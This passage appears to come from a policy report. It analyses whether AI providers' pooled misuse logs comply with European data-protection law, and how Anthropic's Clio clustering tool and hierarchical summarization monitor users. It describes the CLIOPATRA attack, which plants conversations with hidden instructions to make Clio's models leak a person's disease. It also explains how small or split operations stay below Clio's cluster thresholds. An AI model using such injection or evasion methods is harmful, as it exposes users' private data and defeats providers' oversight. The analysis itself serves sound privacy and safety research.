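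Suppose a provider stores every prompt from its European users for 30 days, links the prompts by account, gives each account a misuse score, and bans accounts that score above a threshold. The provider could probably justify most of this system under European data-protection law, but it would have trouble justifying its processing of the health details and other sensitive facts in people's prompts, and any ban that no person reviews.

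| Duty | GDPR article | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 6 | Have one of six permitted grounds for using the data |
| Purpose limitation | 5(1)(b) | Collect data for a specified purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one |
| Data minimisation | 5(1)(c) | Use no more data than the purpose needs |
| Storage limitation | 5(1)(e) | Keep data about identifiable people no longer than the purpose needs |
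| Sensitive categories | 9 | Not use data about health, religion, politics and similar matters unless an exception applies |
| Impact assessment | 35 | Assess high-risk uses before starting them |
| Automated decisions | 22 | Not leave significant decisions about people to software alone, with some exceptions |

### Who is responsible for the log

Most of these duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A processor uses the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. When someone chats with a model at home, the provider is the controller. When the dental practice from the earlier example uses a model to draft letters to patients, the practice is normally the controller and the provider is its processor.

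With the misuse log, however, the provider rather than the practice decided to look for weapons research and chose the 30-day period and the threshold for a ban. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of some use of the data counts as the controller for that use.

Article 32 requires processors, as well as controllers, to keep the service secure, and a provider could plausibly argue that this covers monitoring for thieves using the practice's key. But the provider also monitors the practice's own staff to protect the public, and would presumably continue if the practice told it to stop. For that part of the monitoring, the provider is very likely a controller, even if the contract labels it a processor, because its role depends on who actually makes the decisions.

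As a controller, the provider needs its own legal basis and has to handle requests from people who want to see or erase their data. It also has to inform the people in the log, including patients it may have no way to contact. The dental practice then has to justify passing on patients' details for a purpose unrelated to their dental care, and it must still meet any contractual or professional duty of secrecy.

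### Whether codes take the log outside the law

The GDPR covers only personal data, so a provider might replace account names with codes and argue that the log is no longer personal. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on coded data in EDPS v SRB in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte.

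The Court made three findings, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

- A personal opinion relates to the person who wrote it, because it expresses that person's thinking.
- Coded data are not personal data for everyone in all cases. They may stop being personal for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone.
- The SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected the comments. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte could work out.

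The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically.

The ruling gives little help to a provider that keeps both the log and the list of codes, because the provider can still identify its users. It matters more when the log leaves the company. A coded copy given to an independent university team without the list might not be personal data for that team. The provider would still have to tell users, when collecting their prompts, that such a team might receive the data.

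The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) explains that under the draft, the controller's view of whether people are identifiable also applies to the processor. If the provider can identify the users, the log is therefore also personal data for a contractor that reviews it on the provider's instructions.

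Under this rule, the provider might owe a patient of the dental practice less as an independent controller than as a processor, even though it would then be responsible for the log. Suppose the practice's staff write about "patient 4471" in a prompt. As a processor, the provider has to treat the prompt as personal data because the practice knows who the patient is. As an independent controller, it would judge by its own means of identification and might conclude that the prompt identifies no patient.

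Even the university's position is doubtful when the log contains free text, because language models can identify some people from what they wrote. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification has to be "insignificant in reality", according to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026), and the EDPB expects AI to make identification cheaper and faster.

The draft also sets three tests for anonymous data, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026). The data must not contain a unique combination of facts about one person, include a record that someone could link to that person's record elsewhere, or support specific and meaningful inferences. Data that fail any test need further assessment. A log with a month of prompts under each code would probably fail all three.

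The draft counts people as identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others "in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently" (quoted in Mondaq's *Guidelines On Anonymization*, 2026). A system that can ban an account by its code can treat that account's user differently, so by this standard Magnet's row of ones and zeros would be personal data even after the provider had deleted every conversation it was derived from.

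### Legitimate interests as the legal basis

Consent is a poor legal basis for a misuse log because attackers would refuse it. The obvious alternative is Article 6(1)(f), which allows a company to use data for its own or someone else's "legitimate interests". The EDPB finished its guidance on this basis, *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), on 10 November 2026. A controller has to meet three conditions and document its assessment before it begins processing the data.

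1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time.
2. The controller must need the data. It fails this condition if a less intrusive method could reasonably work just as well.
3. People's own interests, rights and freedoms must not outweigh the interest.

The provider should pass the first test easily. The EDPB lists fraud prevention and information security among the contexts where this basis may apply, and catching hackers is close to both.

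Necessity is harder to show. The provider's best evidence is that Brown and colleagues' one-session monitor did poorly against attacks spread over separate accounts. This supports keeping some information across sessions, which is a weaker claim than needing everyone's full text for a month. Other detectors did fairly well with 30 prompts per user or a row of capabilities. Anthropic has also let eligible customers use Fable without retention while it builds an alternative, and a regulator could ask why retention is necessary for the others.

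The provider could answer that the tests of those other detectors were small and artificial, and that nobody can properly check an alarm without the text. It could also say that it knows its exempt customers better than it knows an anonymous new account. This defence seems reasonable for now, but it will weaken if less intrusive systems prove to work as well in practice, because the EDPB's test compares the log with the available alternatives.

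The balancing test depends on how much the log affects people, what they could reasonably expect, and what the provider does to limit the harm. Most users would never notice the log, and restricting access, banning its use for training, and deleting it early would also help the provider's case. But the prompts are unusually revealing, and many concern people who have never used the service and could not have expected to appear in the log. A user can also object under Article 21, and the provider must then stop using that person's data for this purpose unless it shows compelling grounds for continuing.

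### Purpose limitation

A provider can avoid much of the difficulty with Article 5(1)(b) by naming misuse detection as a purpose before it collects any prompts. Misuse detection is then one of the log's original purposes, so the provider has no reuse to justify.

A purpose as broad as "safety" would barely limit the provider. The same log could help it find hackers, notice a user in a mental-health crisis, and catch a competitor that is copying its model, which is largely a commercial concern. Article 5 requires the purpose to be specified and explicit, so the provider should list the kinds of misuse it looks for. If it later wanted to add another, Article 6(4) would require it to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one and how the change could affect users.

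In November 2025 the European Commission proposed treating later use of data for research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal also defines research broadly enough to include commercial AI development. Under that definition, a provider might try to reuse a misuse log to improve its models. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a first compromise draft by the member states removed the broader definition.

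### How much to keep, and for how long

A log of all prompts is hard to reconcile with data minimisation. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern training data, but they suggest what a regulator might expect. They recommend precise criteria for what to collect, filters that exclude certain categories, and replacing names with codes where feasible. A provider could similarly delete passwords and card numbers before storage, keep account names in a separate system, and drop sessions that look plainly irrelevant, such as requests to convert a recipe from ounces to grams.

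A regulator would probably want evidence that discarding harmless-looking conversations makes detection worse. A provider could argue that any of them may turn out to be part of an attack, but that argument would justify keeping almost anything. Some research detectors worked well without most of a user's history, so a provider that keeps everything would have to explain why it needs to.

Thirty days is fairly short by computer-security standards. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs of who used their systems, and what they did there, for six months to a year. Those logs mostly record events, though, rather than documents.

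A CJEU ruling of December 2023 shows why common practice is a weak defence. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, and similar agencies copied records of people released from their remaining debts from a public register. According to the CJEU's press release, the register kept these records for six months, while the agencies' code of conduct set a three-year period. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* (2023) reports that the Court found the agencies' practice contrary to the GDPR.

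The ruling doesn't decide how long a provider may keep a misuse log, because there is no public register to compare the log with. It does suggest that an industry cannot justify a retention period just by agreeing on it, so a provider that picked 30 days because other companies did would have a weak justification. The test on known attacks proposed earlier would give it a much stronger one. The provider would also have to justify any longer period for flagged conversations separately.

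### Sensitive facts in free text

Article 9 is probably the hardest requirement for the provider to meet. It prohibits using data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions, sex life or certain other matters, unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so even if the provider passes the three-part test, it needs a second justification for the sensitive data.

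In a July 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU ruled on companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data together without being able to separate them. It held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception covers it. A month of all users' prompts will certainly contain more than one sensitive item, so an AI provider cannot avoid the ban by pointing out that most prompts are not sensitive.

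The provider's best reply is that it isn't looking for sensitive data. Hunton reports that the European Data Protection Board, in its comments on web scraping, accepts that existing rulings may help in limited cases where a company collects such data incidentally and in small residual amounts. The provider could strengthen this argument by filtering out health details where it can and never using them in a score.

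However, the EDPB also says there is no general exemption, and health questions are hard to call residual when people regularly ask chatbots about symptoms. The other exceptions also fit poorly. Explicit consent might work for a user who writes about her own illness, but not for a patient whose dentist enters the information. The substantial public interest exception requires a basis in EU or national law with suitable safeguards, so the provider would have to find a law that covers its log.

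If regulators applied Article 9 this strictly everywhere, many services that store free text would struggle to comply, so regulators would probably press for filters and tight access controls before trying to shut a log down. This is a prediction about enforcement, and the provider would still be taking a legal risk.

The scores may also fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of data about criminal convictions and offences to public authorities and to cases that EU or national law authorises. A label such as "preparing a break-in" describes a suspected crime. Whether a private company's suspicion counts as data about an offence is debatable, but a provider that writes its labels as accusations will find it harder to argue that it does not.

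### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data-protection impact assessment when a use of data is likely to create a high risk. Its examples include large-scale use of sensitive data, and systematic, extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. The pooled log seems to fit both.

A provider can nominally comply by describing the system, its risks and its safeguards before launch. Showing that the system is necessary and proportionate should be much harder, because to do it properly the provider would need to estimate how many attacks it would miss without linking, how many innocent accounts it would flag, and how much a shorter log would reduce detection. Most of these numbers are missing from the public research.

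A provider might have good internal estimates, but the GDPR does not require it to publish its data protection impact assessment, so users usually cannot tell whether it has done the calculation or only asserted that the log is necessary. If the assessment finds a high risk that the provider cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the provider to consult the regulator before starting the processing.

### When a score leads to a ban

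Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Whether losing access to a chatbot is serious enough may depend on the user. A freelance programmer could lose the tool that most of her work depends on, and companies that share indicators may refuse her elsewhere. A provider could argue that the user can go to a competitor, which may be right for someone who asks the chatbot for film recommendations.

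The CJEU first interpreted the article in SCHUFA's other case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent the score to banks, which decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a determining role in the banks' decisions. Under the ruling, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons, it is enough that the recipient "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract.

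A ban normally terminates a contract. If the provider's software bans every account whose score passes the threshold, Article 22 clearly applies to a user who is significantly affected. The SCHUFA ruling also makes it risky to add an employee who approves every ban indicated by the score. That ruling concerned a score sent to another company, so applying it to a provider's own reviewers would extend it, but the reviewers would rely on the score in the same way.

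*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a similar practice at Uber, where four drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement in such decisions had been little more than symbolic.

The best defence is a reviewer with the time and authority to overrule the score. Magnet's test implied 36,000 false alarms per million innocent accounts. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 9,000 hours, or about five people working full-time for a year, which a large company could afford.

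The reviewer also needs more than scores to check an alarm. Article 22 therefore gives the provider a reason to keep the text of flagged sessions, while data minimisation is a reason to delete text. Keeping text longer only for flagged accounts would partly satisfy both.

Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for a contract. A provider could argue that it has to suspend a dangerous account at once. It would still have to let the user contest the decision and have a person reconsider it, so a temporary suspension followed by a prompt review would be safer than an immediate permanent ban.

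SCHUFA could matter even more when AI companies share suspicions about users. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, explains that the duty falls on both the agency that makes the score and the lender. If one AI provider tells another that an account is 95% likely to be fraudulent, and the second bans the user because of it, the first could be responsible for an automated decision about someone who was never its customer.

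### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 could change several of these answers. It would have added a rule to the GDPR that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person. *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in February 2026 that this went further than the Court had in EDPS v SRB.

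The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the current definition of personal data and added an Article 25a on when coded data are personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). This would make little difference to a provider that holds the list of codes. A planned EU-wide list of high-risk uses might settle whether a misuse log needs an impact assessment.

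Article 88bis, a provision on AI, could matter much more. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb argues that it would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful as a legitimate interest. If so, the balancing test might hardly constrain a misuse log. But noyb is campaigning against the text, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, quotes a milder description, that the Council clarifies the legal ground while maintaining appropriate safeguards.

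The Council also supports an exception, with added safeguards, for sensitive data used in developing and operating AI systems, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. If "operating" includes monitoring for misuse, the exception could solve much of the Article 9 problem. The Commission had wanted to loosen Article 22 as well, but the member states' first compromise draft dropped that change, according to EDRi.

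None of this is law yet, so a provider has to judge its log by the current rules. As of 24 November, negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### Laws that favour monitoring

Some laws push providers to look for misuse. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, describes one way to meet those duties. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. All of these require providers to keep some records, but none requires them to store every user's prompts or link those prompts by account.

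| Law or code | Main duty | Records the provider has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Information about serious incidents |
| Code of practice | Monitor models after release | Documents about serious incidents, for at least five years |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Keep logs that high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, generate automatically | The logs under the provider's control, usually for at least six months |
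| US Code, title 18, section 2258A | Report apparent child sexual abuse material that the provider knows about | The reported material, for one year |

Article 55 of the AI Act gives a provider its best legal argument for the log, because a provider can hardly reduce the risk of distributed attacks it cannot detect. The code of practice also supports monitoring, but it lets companies choose their methods, such as user feedback, incident forms and privacy-preserving logging.

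A provider might also claim that Article 55 of the AI Act makes the log a legal obligation, which is a separate basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and doesn't require the balancing test. The claim looks weak because Article 55 doesn't mention logs of users' prompts, and the GDPR's preamble calls for such obligations to be clear and precise. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR fully in force. Article 55 is more useful as evidence that the provider's interest is legitimate and important.

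In the United States, section 2258A requires a provider to report child sexual abuse material once it actually knows about it, but expressly does not require it to search for any. A provider could therefore comply without keeping a general log, as long as it reported what it found and preserved that material. It also could not rely on the American statute as its legal obligation for processing data under the GDPR, because that legal basis covers only obligations under EU or member-state law.

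## Anthropic's Clio: clusters of conversations with a minimum size

A provider can make a pooled log less intrusive by showing its analysts descriptions of large groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic announced a tool that does this, Clio, in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Clio has helped the company find networks of accounts whose individual conversations looked harmless, but it is poorly suited to finding small operations. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, the company turns off two of the tool's four privacy protections and can trace the results to individual accounts.

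### From conversations to clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) present Clio as a way to find uses of Claude that nobody thought to look for. Unlike a classifier, which needs a definition of the misuse it should catch, Clio groups a sample of conversations by similarity for an analyst to browse. It works in five steps.

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for and how concerning the conversation is on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers call these answers facets. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
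2. An embedding model turns one written facet, such as the summary of the user's request, into a string of 768 numbers.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means uses these numbers to sort the conversations into k clusters, so that similar requests end up together. Anthropic chooses k, which can be many thousands.
4. A larger model reads a random 50 summaries from each cluster, and 50 from just outside it for contrast. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description.
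5. The larger model groups the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down.

In one of the paper's examples, a WildChat user asks how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio puts the request in a cluster about technical guidance on language models, under a broader heading about machine learning. The analyst sees the names and sizes of the clusters but not the question.

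The researchers estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49. At that price, a provider has little financial reason to limit how many people's conversations it includes.

### Four layers of protection

Clio has four safeguards against revealing who said what.

- Anthropic instructs the first model to leave names, places and other private details out of its summaries.
- Clio drops every cluster that falls below a cluster threshold, which is a minimum number of accounts and of conversations. It needs both minimums, because one person with hundreds of similar conversations could otherwise fill a cluster alone.
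- Anthropic gives the model that describes the clusters the same instruction about private details.
- Another model rates how identifiable the people in each description are, and Clio removes the descriptions that reveal too much.

Tamkin and colleagues don't claim a formal privacy guarantee. They consider two such guarantees difficult to apply to rich written descriptions: k-anonymity, which makes each published record look the same as at least k − 1 others, and differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the output. Unlike a count, a written description of 60 people can include a detail that only one of them mentioned.

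Clio relies on several imperfect privacy layers being unlikely to fail together. The Clio paper acknowledges that the failures may be correlated, which would weaken this approach. Three of the four layers are language models following similar instructions, so if the first model treats a detail as harmless, the others may too.

### Anthropic's own tests

To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about subjects such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and to the model's evasiveness about such material.

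The 84% is the more relevant figure for finding misuse, but the topics averaged about a thousand conversations each, so the test doesn't show whether Clio would detect a topic that came up only twenty times.

To test privacy, the researchers had an automated auditor score real Claude conversations, and the summaries and cluster descriptions Clio produced from them, from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). They counted a score of 1 or 2 as containing private information. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the first summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower.

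This is encouraging, but the sample may have been too small to rule out occasional leaks. The paper's main text gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations, but a list of the runs gives 25,000. If clusters hold about 100 conversations each, as the researchers assume when they estimate costs, the test covered either 50 clusters or 250. If 3% of descriptions leaked something, a test of 50 would still find no leaks about 22% of the time, while a test of 250 would almost certainly find some.

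The auditor also scores how identifiable people are rather than how sensitive the subject is. One example in its instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5 because it contains no identifying details. This scoring is reasonable for a cluster of thousands of people, but much less so for a small group whose members know one another.

### Attacks on cluster descriptions

Later research suggests that both the thresholds and the auditor are weaker than Anthropic's tests imply. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in 3,000 artificial conversations, clustered them and checked which details appeared in the published descriptions. When the software described clusters by quoting typical conversations, it leaked planted details from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. A minimum cluster size of 25 conversations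 and a filter that removed such details together reduced the leaks to zero.

The 50 leaks are weak evidence about Clio, because its descriptions aren't meant to quote anyone. The loss of clusters under the defence is more relevant. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%, but the remaining clusters still held 93% of the planted details, so the lost ones probably contained only about 7% of the conversations. A threshold can hide a large share of the topics, mainly unusual ones, while removing very little of the traffic.

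In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio more directly. Their imagined attacker knows a few facts about someone and wants to learn which disease they have. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for Clio's models. If the target's conversation lands in the same cluster, the planted ones help the cluster pass the size threshold, and the instructions prompt the model to include the disease in the cluster's description. The threshold fails because it counts accounts, and Clio can't tell whether they belong to different people.

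The team hid 100 artificial medical conversations, one at a time, among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. With Claude models running the pipeline, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom identified the disease 39% of the time, compared with 22% when guessing from those facts alone. An attacker who answered only when a description seemed to reveal the disease answered for 17% of targets and was always right.

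At the first layer, the Claude model's summaries still mentioned the disease in 49% of cases, whereas Anthropic's test had found private information in only about 1.5% of summaries. The figures measure different things, because a disease without a name attached would usually pass Anthropic's test. But someone who already knows the patient's age and symptoms doesn't need a name to connect the disease to the patient.

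The auditor did no better. Across four families of models, Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 descriptions that revealed a target's disease, and the auditor rejected none of them. It gave the top score to more than half, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. But the combination of facts identified someone, as with the Portuguese-speaking nurse who keeps bees.

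The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations in the pool and Claude models in the pipeline, it revealed the disease of only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues still consider this a serious breach, because the attacker can be sure about the people the attack does expose.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that attackers would not know when the company was collecting conversations for a study. The planted conversations would also have to be selected by random sampling, and staff read every description before releasing it to outside researchers.

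Random sampling seems to be the strongest of these defences. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, a target's only conversation on a subject has a 0.1% chance of being included, however many conversations the attacker plants. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances could learn about a study in advance, and that planting a huge number of conversations is realistic. Anthropic's own report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts makes the second point hard to dismiss. But neither advance knowledge nor planted conversations would help the attacker get a particular person into the sample. An attacker who didn't care whom they exposed would have better odds, but the team has not tested that.

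The privacy specialist Ted, in *Research highlight*, takes a similar middle position. He notes that researchers have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against people who can add their own records. He also accepts that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, because the sampling provides some protection and he thought at the time that Anthropic was probably not publishing the data. He objects that Anthropic presented the design itself as private, without relying on those conditions.

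Anthropic has since published cluster descriptions from studies by three outside research groups. It first gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the descriptions. They identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that those descriptions don't reveal users' identities, but the specialists worked from finished results and did not plant conversations, so the test doesn't address the concern raised by Annamalai and colleagues. In response to the open-source finding, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which would also hide more small groups.

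### Misuse that Clio found

Clio's clearest success came in late September 2024, when Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic to produce spam. Anthropic removed the accounts because their coordination broke its rules, even though no single conversation did. Tamkin and colleagues describe two similar cases. In one, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play, and in the other, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

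Some of these accounts varied their wording enough to evade software that looks for matching text, but Clio could still group them because it compares the meaning of the summaries. The cases are evidence from actual use that pooling can reveal distributed misuse, which most of the research detectors have shown only in simulations. But the researchers do not say how many accounts Anthropic removed, how many innocent accounts its staff examined, or whether a simpler tool that compared sign-up details would have found the same networks.

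Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect. After releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, it clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude was doing so, and took action against some accounts. Before the US elections that year, it did the same with conversations about politics. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material.

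A third use is checking other detectors. For each cluster in a set of 500,000 conversations, the researchers compared Claude's average concern score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the cluster. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to both false positives and false negatives by the classifiers.

- **Harmless conversations that the classifiers flagged:** job seekers asking for help with their CVs, programmers with questions about security or networking, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.
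- **Forbidden conversations that they missed:** translations of sexually explicit text, which the classifiers often failed to flag. They also caught only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

Claude's concern score can also be wrong. It agreed fairly well with human ratings of 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84), but comparing it with the classifiers' results won't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share. Still, the benefit of this use justifies the privacy risk. Anthropic can correct a classifier that wrongly flags CVs without finding out whose CVs they were, and the correction spares innocent users further false alarms.

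### When Anthropic traces a cluster to accounts

Anthropic has to know which accounts are in a spam network to remove it, so it runs Clio differently when looking for misuse. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, an Anthropic help page for customers, calls this "a different version of Clio".

| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to leave out private details | Yes | Apparently yes |
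| Minimum number of accounts and conversations | Yes | No |
| Model that removes identifying descriptions | Yes | No |
| Staff can link results to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes outside researchers or the public | A small number of authorised staff |

According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's announcement of the tool, the company's Trust and Safety team looks for clusters whose names suggest a violation, such as "incite hateful behavior". The team can then identify the accounts behind a cluster and review them individually. Designated team members may read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically ban anyone based on Clio's results.

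The safety runs cover ordinary Claude users and some API customers, but leave out certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR).

Access controls are a sensible protection, but they are weaker than the protections they replace. In a research run, an analyst who is curious about a small group cannot see its data. In a safety run, Anthropic has to rely on rules and staff supervision to stop the analyst from looking. Anthropic has not published how many people have this access, how strong a suspicion they need before opening an account, or how many innocent users' conversations they have read.

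The screening question for the election monitoring selected any conversation related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely". Because this was a safety run, Anthropic's staff could see small clusters of these conversations and link them to accounts, although most of the users had presumably done nothing wrong. A similar exercise before a European election would need a strong justification under Article 9 of the GDPR.

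An innocent account can also end up in a suspicious cluster. When Tamkin and colleagues checked clusters by hand, about 3% of the conversations in each did not clearly belong there. Cluster names can also mislead. Anthropic instructed the model to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and now warns that descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

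### What a threshold hides

In research runs, a group one account below the threshold never appears as its own cluster. Suppose a sample contains the four groups below, each of which would form its own cluster without the threshold.

| Invented group | Accounts in the sample | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam network | 300 | Shown | Shown |
| Fraud ring | 49 | Hidden | Shown |
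| Patients with a rare disease | 12 | Hidden | Shown |
| Attackers preparing a break-in | 4 | Hidden | Hidden |

Lowering the threshold to 10 reveals the fraud ring, but also the patients. If the cluster description includes their questions about how to stop treatment, a relative who knows that one of them uses Claude could make a good guess about what that person has been asking. The break-in is still hidden, and a threshold low enough to reveal it would also reveal any four people who share an unusual problem.

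Clio can merge clusters that are too small instead of dropping them, but then one description covers several activities. Readers can also sometimes infer a group that has been hidden. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", so the one remaining conversation must be "high".

Sampling can cause Clio to miss larger operations. Suppose Clio samples 1% of conversations and drops clusters with fewer than 50 accounts. If an operation has 100 accounts with 20 conversations each, each account has a 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, chance of appearing in the sample. About 18 accounts would appear, so Clio would drop the cluster. The operation would need about 275 accounts before 50 of them were likely to appear.

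A campaign like the one OpenAI found in July 2026, in which over 4,000 users sent about four requests each, would be harder to hide. If each request were a separate conversation, about 158 accounts would appear in the same sample. That would be enough to pass the threshold, even though each account sent far fewer requests.

Safety runs have no minimum cluster size, but they can still miss small groups. The k-means algorithm assigns every conversation to one of k clusters, so a group too small to form its own cluster joins the nearest large one. Tamkin and colleagues keep k secret because knowing it would help attackers work out how much coordinated activity could go undetected.

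Suppose 20 conversations about making a poison end up in a cluster of 1,000, and the rest are chemistry homework. The model that names the cluster is given only 50 summaries, and the chance that none of the 20 is among them is more than one in three. Even if one or two are included, the model is instructed to choose a name that fits most of the conversations. The concern scores would not help much either. If all 20 scored 5 and everything else scored 1, the cluster's average would be 1.08.

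Anthropic can make such a group easier to see by clustering only the conversations that a model flags as concerning. This works when each conversation contains some sign of harm, but that filter would remove conversations that look innocent individually, like those in the spam network.

Clio is therefore best at finding large, repetitive misuse, in which many accounts ask for nearly the same thing. Examples include spam, resold access and attempts to copy a model. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for rare but very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

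Clio is also poorly suited to detecting an attack split into different kinds of tasks. In Houze's example, the question about a weakness in a company's software would probably go into one cluster and the question about remote access into another, each alongside many legitimate security questions. Detecting that attack would require summarizing one account's activity across its conversations, but Clio mainly describes what many accounts have in common.

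## Summaries of summaries: monitoring computer-use agents

Anthropic monitors individual accounts with a different method, hierarchical summarization. A model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes those summaries into a report on the account, and human reviewers start from the report. Anthropic built the method for agents that operate a computer, because their misuse can consist of ordinary actions repeated many times. Reviewers can find such misuse while reading much less raw data. But the report is also a profile of whoever used the account, and it can't include anything the first round of summaries left out.

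### Clicks that look the same

Since October 2024, Claude has been able to move a cursor, click and type on a virtual keyboard (Anthropic, *Developing a computer use model*). It decides what to do by interpreting the contents of the screen (Anthropic, *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*). The record of a task can therefore contain whatever was on the screen, such as a colleague's unrelated email.

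*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how Anthropic monitors Claude's computer use feature. In the paper's example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site's interface or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to cheat advertisers. A single click looks the same in both cases, so the fraud is visible only in the volume and pattern of clicks.

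Monitoring systems often add up a classifier's results to calculate each user's violation rate. If the classifier labels every click harmless, that rate is still zero after 5,000 clicks. Anthropic also wanted to find kinds of misuse that nobody had defined in advance, as it had with Clio.

### From one interaction to a report on an account

The method has four steps.

1. A model reads one interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response. This can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often less than a word) and include images. The model reduces it to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language.
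2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report that breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic also instructs it to flag clearly harmful activity that the definitions don't cover.
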